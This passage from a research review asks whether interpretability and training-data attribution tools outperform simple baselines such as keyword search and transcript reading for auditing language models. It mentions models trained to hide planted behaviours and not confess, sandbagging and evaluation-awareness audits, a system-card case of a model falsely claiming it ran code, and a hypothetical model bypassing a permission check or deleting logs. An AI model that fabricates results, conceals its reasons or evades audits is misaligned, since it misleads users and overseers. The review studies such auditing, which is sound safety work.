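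Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this defense against four cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The natural language autoencoder pointed to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for each model on every case.

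This is a useful text-only baseline for discovery. However, the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Someone also has to work out which of the five guesses is right, and CHIVE tests that step.

### Do descriptions of activations add anything to the input?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already compared such descriptions with a text-only baseline in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, to find out whether these methods reveal anything that isn't available from the input. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts one activation into a second model while that model completes a prompt, and LIT, which fine-tunes the second model to answer questions about the activations of all the input's tokens.

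The questions came from an existing benchmark of simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. For the baseline, the researchers gave the second model the input text instead of the activations. In the main comparison, both models started as copies of one model. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Works from | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
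| LIT | activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary question answering | input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A model can therefore do well on this benchmark without any activations. Li and colleagues next trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and had ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Llama's average accuracy was again 0.64. LIT could therefore get its score by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge, although this result doesn't prove that it does.

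To separate what the two models knew, the researchers fine-tuned the target model on facts about invented people, such as their countries and favorite foods. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the person's name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it did so 3% of the time. The second model's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled facts the target model had learned.

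When the countries and foods were invented too, both methods scored zero. That test is very hard because the second model would have to produce names it had never seen. The shuffled version doesn't require this, but LIT still got at most 8% right on any kind of fact.

Li and colleagues also taught the second model the invented facts. LIT then averaged 24% when the target model had learned the facts and 27% when it hadn't. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. But a method that reports what the target model has learned should score higher when the target model has learned the answer.

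The study covers two older methods on models with about eight billion parameters, so newer tools may do better. Bazzani and Mossing found that their tool did, but only against a weak baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's historical period or a writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the descriptions contained something it couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either.

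### Models trained to answer questions about themselves

A model might also have information about itself that an outside reader can't see. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and also trained each to predict the other's behavior using the same data. Both models improved greatly, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B was the best at explaining itself on a narrower task, predicting whether a change to a model's activations would change its answer.

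*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more practical version. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that answers questions about the assistant, and used CHIVE's method to produce part of the training data. On tests of misbehavior such as sycophancy and reward hacking, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside language model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

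This clearly beats a transcript-only baseline, but access to the model's internals may not be the reason. Two outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both also scored well below the outside reader that had no such training, so they may have been weaker models or learned badly from the data. The observer also led only when answering immediately, and it and the outside reader scored about the same when both could reason first.

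## Why cheap methods keep matching expensive ones

The eight cases differ in their tasks, their methods and what a high score means. The table gives one main comparison from each.

| Task | Cheap method | Expensive method | Winner | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace facts to fine-tuning data | BM25 | TracIn | BM25 on real facts, TracIn on invented ones | Rank of sentences labeled as stating the fact |
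| Trace facts to web text | BM25 | TrackStar | BM25 on support, TrackStar on influence | Support: whether a passage states the fact. Influence: change in the answer's probability after one training step |
| Trace swapped facts | BM25 | Gradient cosine | Gradient cosine | Share of examples with the same swap in the top 50 |
| Trace invented functions and sorting rules | BM25 | EK-FAC | BM25, with a near tie on functions after the repair | Share of the fact's documents at the top of the ranking |
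| Find the most damaging of many bad examples | Safety classifier | Influence scores | Influence scores | Misaligned answers after removal and retraining |
| Detect a concept in a text | Bag of words | Sparse autoencoder feature | Bag of words, with a tie when labeled texts choose the feature | Separation of texts with and without the concept |
| Discover a planted behavior | Scaffolded prompts | Activation tools | Scaffolded prompts | Whether one of ten guesses names the behavior |
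| Predict the effect of a prompt edit | Reading the transcript | Activation tools | Tie | Separation of edits that matter from edits that don't |

Five explanations have some supporting evidence, but each makes a prediction that at least one case contradicts, so none alone accounts for the whole pattern.

### Answer keys that reward shared words

If documents count as correct partly because they share words with the queries, keyword search has an advantage unrelated to explaining the model. Rewording the queries without changing the documents should remove much of that advantage.

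Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) tried this on ordinary document search in *FORMBENCH*. Their benchmark has 55,352 questions about chemical formulations in US patents, such as coatings and cosmetics. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each question from the passage that answers it. In the harder version, a search method has to find that passage among about a million, most of them from related areas of chemistry. BM25 scored 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the only model to beat it was one the researchers had trained on the benchmark's own questions. They found this unsurprising because questions written from a passage tend to reuse its words.

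GPT-4o then reworded 1,500 of the test questions in up to three rounds. This cut the share of a question's words that also appear in the right passage, weighted by rarity, from 69% to 26%.

| Search method | Original questions | One rewrite | Lowest overlap | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.085 | −77% |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.123 | −48% |
| Qwen3 embeddings, trained on FormBench | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.216 | −48% |

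Scores for four other embedding models fell by 43–52%. The trained Qwen3 model scored 1.1 times as high as BM25 on the original questions and 2.5 times as high on the most heavily reworded ones, so shared words had clearly helped BM25, though how much is less certain. Venugopal and colleagues haven't checked whether the reworded questions kept their meaning, and in the later rounds they aimed for low overlap, which may have removed details that any method would need. A single rewrite with no such target lowered BM25's score by 22% and the six embedding models' scores by 7–10%.

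Several of the eight cases have a similar bias. The labels on the 2022 fact-tracing benchmark rely partly on string matching, and BM25 fell behind TracIn when the spelling of the invented facts varied. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, every document about a function contains its unique name.

Natural language inference provides an earlier example, which *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (Chen and Jacucci, 2026) also cites as a precedent. The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. In 2018, several groups, including Gururangan and colleagues, trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. These classifiers did much better than chance, even though the correct answer depends on the premise, because the people asked to write the hypotheses had left clues in the wording, such as negations in sentences meant to contradict the premise. Similar clues partly explain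 the bag-of-words result on concept detection, as Wu and colleagues note.

Biased answer keys can't explain all the results. BM25 also found more supporting passages than TrackStar in web text, where a language model judged whether each passage stated the fact. For prompt edits, the correct answers come from experiments on the model and don't depend on shared words, but the expensive methods still did no better than the cheap ones.

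### How an average can hide semantic ability

A benchmark's result also depends on how many of its queries share words with their evidence. Suppose 90 out of 100 queries share rare words with their evidence and 10 don't. A lexical method that finds the evidence for 95% of the first group and none of the second scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Another method finds it for 80% of both groups and scores 0.80. The lexical method wins, although it finds nothing for the 10 queries that require some grasp of meaning. If 16 queries shared no rare words with their evidence, the two methods would score about the same.

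Chen and Jacucci found a real case of this when they tested how well search methods match an instruction, such as "tap Settings", to the right element on a phone screen, using only the text attached to each element. Some elements have a label that people can read, while others have only an internal identifier. The table shows how often each method ranked the right element first. The last row is the weighted average of the other two.

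| Target element | Number of steps | BM25 | Qwen3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable label | 32,646 | 55.7% | 48.1% |
| Internal identifier only | 9,669 | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Both groups | 42,315 | 44.4% | 39.9% |

BM25 scored higher on average, although the embedding model found about twice as many of the elements without a readable label as BM25 did. That advantage is of limited use because the embedding model still missed seven out of eight of these elements. For elements with no text at all, every method did worse than random choice.

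Averages can also hide cases where the expensive method helps. The activation tools look weak when averaged over all 56 AuditBench models, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that they helped on the models trained on documents and fine-tuned not to confess.

### Expensive estimates with repairable errors

An expensive method may do worse than a lexical baseline because it estimates the right quantity badly. If so, a better estimate should close the gap on the same data.

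The Controlled Attribution Benchmark gives the strongest evidence for this. Without changing any documents or retraining any models, Yu and colleagues raised the recall of six gradient methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all the datasets, by changing the loss and averaging only the highest token scores. TrackStar's results also support this, since dividing each gradient by its length made the rankings much better.

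But repaired gradient methods often still fall well short of BM25. The best one found only about half of the documents that BM25 found for the sorting rules. On web text, even with all its corrections, TrackStar had only half of BM25's MRR for support.

Sparse autoencoders have improved even less on tests of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to repair autoencoder probes that did badly when the test texts changed, by dropping features whose labels looked irrelevant. This raised the probes' AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, far less than their AUC had fallen.

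A successfully repaired method may still trail BM25 at finding support. In Yu and colleagues' retraining test on real facts, the repaired EK-FAC picked more damaging examples than BM25 but far fewer of the labeled sentences. The repair had improved EK-FAC's estimate of influence, which the labels don't measure.

### Scores for support, methods for influence

The mismatch explanation fits the fact-tracing cases best. If it is correct, gradient methods should lose when the score counts documents that state a fact and win when researchers remove documents and retrain. Three studies ran retraining tests on versions of the 2022 benchmark, with methods including TRAK, EK-FAC and LESS. In each, at least one gradient method found fewer of the labeled sentences than BM25 but chose examples whose removal hurt the model more.

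The mismatch should matter less for facts that are new to the model, because the model can learn more from a sentence that states a new fact. Consistent with this, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's advantage over the labeled sentences was smaller on facts the model got wrong.

Some results go against the prediction. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, training on the texts BM25 selected changed the model's output far more than training on those TrackStar selected. In Rosser and Lee's control experiment, a language model beat EK-FAC after retraining, though the task only required separating financial advice from ordinary chat.

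The explanation also doesn't apply to the last case in the table. The effect of a prompt edit is a causal quantity, so the score rewards the kind of knowledge people hope to get from activation tools, but the tools didn't help.

### Behavior that depends on words

Keyword methods may also do well because particular words help cause the behavior. If so, these methods should succeed even on causal tests, and fail when a behavior doesn't depend on particular words.

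Some behaviors that Karvonen and colleagues found in ordinary use depend on a single phrase. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Another model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions included a rule to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, it responded that the file was missing. An explanation that names these phrases is correct, but a keyword search couldn't have picked them out. Karvonen and colleagues' system found them by editing the prompt.

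Chen and Jacucci argue that shared words are often a valid way to find a target screen element, because people refer to a button by the words on it. A negation in a hypothesis is different, since it gives no information about what the premise entails. When Chen and Jacucci hid the target's text but kept the other elements' text, BM25 and the embedding models all did worse, by 22 to 38 percentage points. A small embedding model they trained on the task ranked the right element first 69.4% of the time, better than BM25, but only 15.1% of the time when they hid the target's text.

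This suggests that some ties occur because the expensive method is matching words too. Chen and Jacucci predicted an embedding model's success on each target with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88, using only the target's rank under two lexical methods, the number of elements on the screen and the type of label. The best version of TracIn on the 2022 benchmark also depended on shared tokens. The embedding models' losses on FormBench after rewording may come from lost word matches as well as lost meaning.

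Two of the earlier experiments are clear exceptions. The bad career advice that caused emergent misalignment and the number sequences that taught a model to prefer cats contain no words that point to the resulting behavior.

### Text that already contains the answer

A tool that reads activations can't add much if a capable reader can get the same information from the text. It should help most when the information isn't anywhere in the conversation, and it should help weak readers more than strong ones.

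The difference between planted and natural behaviors fits this explanation. A planted secret word stands out in the activations because the conversation never mentions it, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually a detail of the prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing's small Qwen model usually did better when given descriptions of its activations, but Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger reader, did even better with the text alone.

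Karvonen and colleagues go further and expect a frontier model to almost always guess the approximate cause of an odd behavior within 10 to 100 attempts. Their evidence is four published cases, with ten attempts per model. For a model that ignored a faulty calculator, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 both named the published cause first in all ten attempts. For a model that answered an English prompt in Russian, Opus 4.5 named the published cause first in only three attempts and left it out of its top three guesses in four. The older Opus 4.1 named it first in nine. A tool could have saved some work in the Russian case.

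A reader's ability to understand text can't explain the success of BM25 or a bag of words, since neither understands anything. This explanation also doesn't fit AuditBench well. Agents reliably found flattery and self-promotion by chatting, since both appear in a model's ordinary answers. But the best text-only tools did much better than ordinary chat overall because they made the model produce new text, which an agent reading the existing conversation would never have seen.

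Influence on training is the clearest exception. Paulo and colleagues found that the same examples ranked differently for different models, and nobody could work out those differences by reading the examples.

### Equal scores from different rankings

Two methods with the same score may identify different training examples. If ten documents state a fact, one method can find five of them and another method can find the other five, giving both a recall of 0.5.

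Schoenegger and Roth compared rankings directly instead of scoring them on a task. They fine-tuned seven open models on each of five datasets, then applied 12 attribution methods to 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. Four methods use gradients, three use the studied model's internal states, two use outside embedding models and three use shared words.

One measure of agreement between two methods is the correlation between their rankings. Another is how accurately one method's scores predict which of two random documents the other ranks higher, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% consisted of a lexical method and an outside embedding model. Correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible. These patterns changed little across models and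 datasets.

The methods differed in which examples they treated as similar. BM25, a keyword search method, often grouped examples that used the same prompt template. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings from outside the model sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. A gradient method and BM25 could therefore get the same benchmark score while relying on different properties of the data.

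The disagreement with BM25 may be somewhat exaggerated, because Schoenegger and Roth represented each document by its BM25 scores against all the training documents, then compared these lists of scores. Unlike in ordinary keyword search, two documents can be similar by this measure without sharing any words.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different families get similar task scores because they agree on the relative importance of individual documents, even if their full rankings differ. They didn't measure task scores, so this is an untested hypothesis, and their prediction test gives it little support. The test fits a regression for each query with a single input, the difference between one method's scores for the two documents. Such a regression can only keep that method's order or reverse it. If the two methods agree on a share $c$ of the pairs, then

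$$\text{accuracy}\approx\max(c,\,1-c)=\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},\qquad \tau=2c-1$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation for that query. The accuracy depends only on the size of the correlation, not on its sign. Suppose two methods agree on 80% of pairs for half of the queries and on 20% for the other half. The accuracy is 80% for every query, but the average correlation is zero, and anyone who used one method in place of the other would get the order mostly backwards half of the time. This could be why Schoenegger and Roth found high accuracy but negligible correlation between simple gradient methods and the one that uses the Hessian.

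In Chen and Jacucci's phone-screen test, two methods with similar scores were right at partly different steps. BM25 ranked the right element first 55.7% of the time, and an embedding model called BGE did so 52.0% of the time. Choosing whichever method was right at each step would have added seven percentage points to BM25's score. A standard way of combining the two rankings added only 1.2 points, because it can't identify which method is right.

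Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both methods from the same family when using a low-compute method to narrow down the data before running a high-compute one. Some of Grosse and colleagues' work goes against this advice by using a keyword filter before a gradient method.

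## Which baselines an auditing tool should have to beat

An auditing tool is worth using only if investigators learn something from it that they wouldn't have learned from a simpler method. Different simple methods did well in the eight cases, so a tool that beats one of them may still lose to another. The table lists seven baselines. Each one from keyword search down to questioning the model can use something that the one above it can't. The last baseline is the tool itself with its information about the model scrambled.

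| Baseline | What beating it shows | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The output has some connection to the right answer | Common practice in retraining tests |
| Keyword search | The tool finds more than shared words | Inference from the fact-tracing results |
| Outside embedding model | The tool finds more than similar meaning | Inference from the fact-tracing results |
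| Trained text classifier | The tool finds more than the patterns that labeled examples reveal | Inference from DebugLM, described below |
| Language model reading the same transcript or data | The tool adds something a capable reader would miss | Proposed by Karvonen and colleagues for transcripts; inference for training data |
| Questioning the model at equal cost | The tool is a better use of the budget than more conversation | Chat baseline used by Sheshadri and colleagues; equal cost is an inference |
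| The same tool with randomized internals | The benefit comes from information about the model | Proposed by Korznikov and colleagues for sparse autoencoders; inference for other tools |

An auditing tool should beat every baseline that applies, not just the most sophisticated one. BM25, a keyword search method, found more supporting passages in web text than an outside embedding model did, so a tool could beat the embedding model and still lose to BM25.

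A random-choice baseline should get as many attempts as the tool. AuditBench agents make ten guesses about a planted behavior, so the matching baseline is ten guesses from an agent that knows what kinds of behavior researchers usually plant but has never talked to the model.

Giving each method the same amount of compute can change a comparison a great deal. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, an agent could ask a natural language autoencoder to describe up to 160 activations per claim. At about 500 tokens per description, the autoencoder would generate 80,000 tokens, using a network as large as the studied model. The researchers limited the studied model's responses to 500 tokens, so the same compute could produce 160 responses, enough to try five prompt edits with 30 responses each. Their test had to forbid such experiments, but an auditor who wants to know why a model did something has no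 reason to avoid them.

The comparison should also be between investigators, not just between the outputs of their tools, because AuditBench's agents often failed to use good evidence.

Researchers can randomize a sparse autoencoder by training a second one with some of its parts fixed at random values. Korznikov and colleagues gave both versions the same starting weights, data order and settings, and each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. For a tool that describes activations in words, a control that takes less compute would be to give the agent descriptions from a different conversation. If the agent does just as well, the benefit must come from something else, such as instructions that make it think for longer. A control that is harder to beat would use descriptions in the same style that a language model wrote from the text alone.

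### A trained text classifier beats DebugLM

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name the dataset behind their own answers. Each dataset has a tag. The model trains on every example both in its ordinary form and with a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. A developer who later adds the marker to a prompt gets an answer followed by a tag.

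The five datasets cover invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models without tags and used four text-only methods to work out which dataset each response came from. One of these methods was a one-billion-parameter Llama classifier that they fine-tuned on the same datasets. The table shows each method's average accuracy across the five datasets.

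| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Outside embedding model | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Trained text classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

The classifier did at least as well as DebugLM on every dataset with both models. Mo and colleagues treat the classifier as an upper bound for methods that examine a finished response, and argue that DebugLM comes close without needing a second model. DebugLM is slightly faster (1.46 seconds per answer on Llama, compared with 1.56), but developers have to build it in during training. Llama also scored 6.5 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with DebugLM than before any fine-tuning, though ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the drop.

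A baseline is a fair test only if someone has tried to make it work. If Mo and colleagues had compared DebugLM only with BM25, DebugLM would have looked like a huge improvement. BM25 scored 0% on the multiple-choice dataset, probably because they built a separate index for each dataset, so each index had its own rarity weights. An answer such as "C" is common among multiple-choice answers but rare elsewhere, so a match in any other dataset would have scored higher. A single index for all five datasets would probably have fixed this.

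DebugLM did win some comparisons. It was better than the search methods at identifying which of 199 invented authors an answer was about. When a question needed knowledge from two sources, DebugLM named both in over 99% of cases, while the classifier did so in about 95%. But each method had ten attempts, with no penalty for also naming wrong sources, so a method that varied its answers more had an advantage.

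Mo and colleagues also turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. DebugLM still did well, but the text-only methods' performance collapsed, which the researchers take as proof that DebugLM had learned more than surface similarity. However, they gave the text-only methods only the response, while DebugLM also had the question. A response like "B" contains almost no information about where it came from, so a classifier given both the question and the response would be a fairer baseline.

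In another test, DebugLM identified the right dataset for 100% of reworded questions about the invented authors. All of those questions belonged to the same dataset, so a program that always named that dataset would have scored 100% too.

In these tests, the correct answer is the dataset a question came from. Mo and colleagues didn't remove datasets and retrain the model to check whether the data caused its responses. A high score therefore shows that a method can tell which dataset a conversation resembles, a task well suited to a text classifier.

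### Different claims need different comparisons

Which baselines matter most for a tool depends on what its users say it has found. Matching baselines to claims in this way is an inference from the earlier cases, except for the transcript comparison, which Karvonen and colleagues propose.

| Claim | Most important baselines | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| "This text states it" | Keyword search, embeddings, a language model reading the text | Find the documents that state a fact among near-copies that don't |
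| "This data caused it" | Random examples and the top picks of each text-only method | Remove the examples and retrain |
| "The model believed it" | A language model reading the same transcript, the tool with randomized internals | Change the situation so that the belief should change the behavior |

If users claim only that a gradient method finds influential documents, then removing its picks and retraining should change the model's behavior more than removing BM25's picks does. The method doesn't also have to beat BM25 at finding documents that state a fact. Random removal alone is too weak a control for the retraining test, because removing any relevant examples may have an effect.

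Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to test. Suppose a description of a model's activations suggests that the model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check. Researchers could clearly forbid the bypass in the prompt. If the model still bypasses the check, the belief probably wasn't necessary for the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues recommend experiments like this but warn that changing only the suspected cause is often difficult.

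Researchers often read a model's internal representations after it has acted, and a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. If a model has just deleted a log file, the deletion is already in the text, and a description that mentions concealment may only reflect what any reader would infer from that text. A reading from before the deletion would be better evidence, unless a language model given the text up to the same point also predicted the deletion.

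### A worked comparison

Suppose two agents investigate the same 100 cases. One has only the transcripts and solves 55. The other also has an interpretability tool and solves 60. Because the cases are the same, we can compare the agents case by case:

| | Tool agent succeeds | Tool agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Text-only agent succeeds** | 48 | 7 |
| **Text-only agent fails** | 12 | 33 |

The 48 cases that both agents solved and the 33 that neither solved don't show which agent is better. That leaves 19 cases. If the tool made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go to either agent, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, is

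$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{19}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{19}=\frac{2\times 94{,}184}{524{,}288}\approx 0.36$$

A useless tool would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time, but the result doesn't show that the tool is useless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so the tool could be slightly harmful or very helpful. If the tool really solves 12% of all cases that text alone misses, and misses 7% that text alone solves, researchers would need about 600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

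The 12 cases that only the tool agent solved still deserve study, because the test concerns the average effect and the tool may help with only one kind of case. Suppose the model was concealing the reason for its behavior in 10 of the 12, and in none of the seven losses. The split on concealment cases would then be 10 to 0 (*p* = 0.002). Researchers who noticed this pattern only after looking at the results couldn't rely on that *p*-value, since some pattern will appear in almost any set of 12. But they could collect new cases of concealment and repeat the comparison.

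Researchers should first check how many of the 12 cases that only the tool agent solved are due to chance. Agents don't give the same answer every time, so a second run of the text-only agent would also solve some cases that the first run missed. If it gained 11 cases and lost 10, chance could explain the tool agent's 12. Running both agents ten more times on each of the 12 would help separate luck from a real advantage. If the tool agent solves a case nine times out of ten and the text-only agent solves it once, it is worth finding out which tool output made the difference and whether the agent still succeeds when researchers replace that output with output from another conversation.

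The seven losses should be treated the same way. They may show when the tool misleads an agent, as it did when a predictor wrongly concluded that a word didn't matter because no description mentioned it.

### What recent system cards report

Karvonen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that most case studies in system cards omit what a reader of the transcript alone would have concluded. They say this omission generally makes it impossible to tell how much evidence the interpretability tools added. They suggest stating which information is visible in the transcript and which comes only from the tool.

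Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, does not compare its analysis of the model's internals with one based only on transcripts. The analysis used transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's activations differed from what it wrote or went beyond what its behavior showed. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model considered important, and people reviewed the groups.

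In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". But the model had no way to run code in that conversation, so a careful reader could have known the claim was false without the autoencoder. The autoencoder could add evidence that the model represented the claim as false while writing it. To test this, Anthropic could have asked a language model to describe the same passage from the text alone. If it also wrote that the result was made up, the autoencoder's description would be much weaker evidence.

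The other example is a simulated conversation, set over many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model handled it well, but the descriptions called the conversation a "reward-model scoring example". Here the card partly separates the two kinds of evidence, noting that nothing in the conversation mentioned graders, but that much later the model's visible reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test. But auditors already look for signs that a model thinks it is being tested, so even here the tool supported an existing suspicion.

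The card also describes an audit that used only transcripts to check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A grader model rated 800 transcripts and found almost nothing suspicious. This audit can't serve as a baseline for the autoencoder because it covered different conversations and addressed a different question.

According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, reports how often awareness of being tested affects behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

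To interpret the 43%, you would need to know how often the same judge gives a score of 6 or more when it sees only the transcript, or when it sees readings from a different transcript. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, an autoencoder's descriptions almost never stated a causal link. That study covered different behaviors and models, but this judge could also be inferring many of the connections from the transcript. Both system cards come from one company, so they don't show what other developers do.

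### Objections to requiring baselines

One objection is that text becomes unreliable when a model conceals its reasons. A tool that reads activations might then be the only source of evidence, and a test on honest models would undervalue it.

This is a good reason to include concealment in the tests, but not to drop the baselines. If text fails in such cases, the text-only agent will score badly and the tool will beat it easily. AuditBench tested this by training models not to confess, and the strictest training reduced confessions to about 1–2% of test prompts. Questioning with automatically generated prompts still beat the activation tools overall, because models can reveal a behavior without admitting to it. The objection still has some force because future models may conceal things much better than models trained to do so.

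Others may argue that a tool doesn't have to be more accurate than a reader if it provides an independent check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders this way before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoders suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers supported their findings with other methods, including changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues agree that such corroboration can be valuable.

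A second opinion is more useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Of the 100 cases in the worked example, the text-only agent fails on 45 and the tool agent on 40. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 18 cases (0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18). But they fail together on 33, so the tool agent catches far fewer of the text-only agent's mistakes than an independent check would. Some overlap is unavoidable because some cases are harder than others. Running the text-only agent a second time would show how many of its mistakes a check without the tool could catch.

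A tool's agreement with a claim is also weak evidence if the tool would have agreed even if the claim were false. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, suggestive hints appeared in the descriptions for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If a reader initially thought a claim had a 50% chance of being true, such a hint should raise that estimate only to 61% (0.47 / (0.47 + 0.30)). It should raise the estimate even less for someone who has read the transcript, because the hints mostly repeated evidence already in it.

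The third worry is that a rule based on today's behaviors could lead people to discard tools they will need later. Karvonen and colleagues' test covers mostly simple behaviors that occur in at least 30% of responses, so it doesn't measure whether a tool can find rare ones. If activations contain the causal information that current tools miss, better tools might pass the same test.

A baseline requirement can be limited to cases where someone uses a tool's output as evidence that a model is safe, without restricting which tools researchers develop. A tool that only matches a transcript reader could still be worth improving, but its findings shouldn't make anyone more confident than the transcript does, unless an experiment supports them.

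Developers can also repeat the tests as models and tools change. One full run of Karvonen and colleagues' system costs about $3,300 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the studied model. But the tests may become harder to build, because more capable models had fewer odd behaviors with a clear cause. The same 4,714 prompts produced 1,497 usable claims for Qwen3-8B and 1,076 for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

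Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activation tools may be valuable for scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual readings. Their experiment doesn't measure this use, so testing it requires a different comparison. The natural baseline is a text classifier or language model that scans the same transcripts on the same budget, and the test should count how many real problems each method finds.
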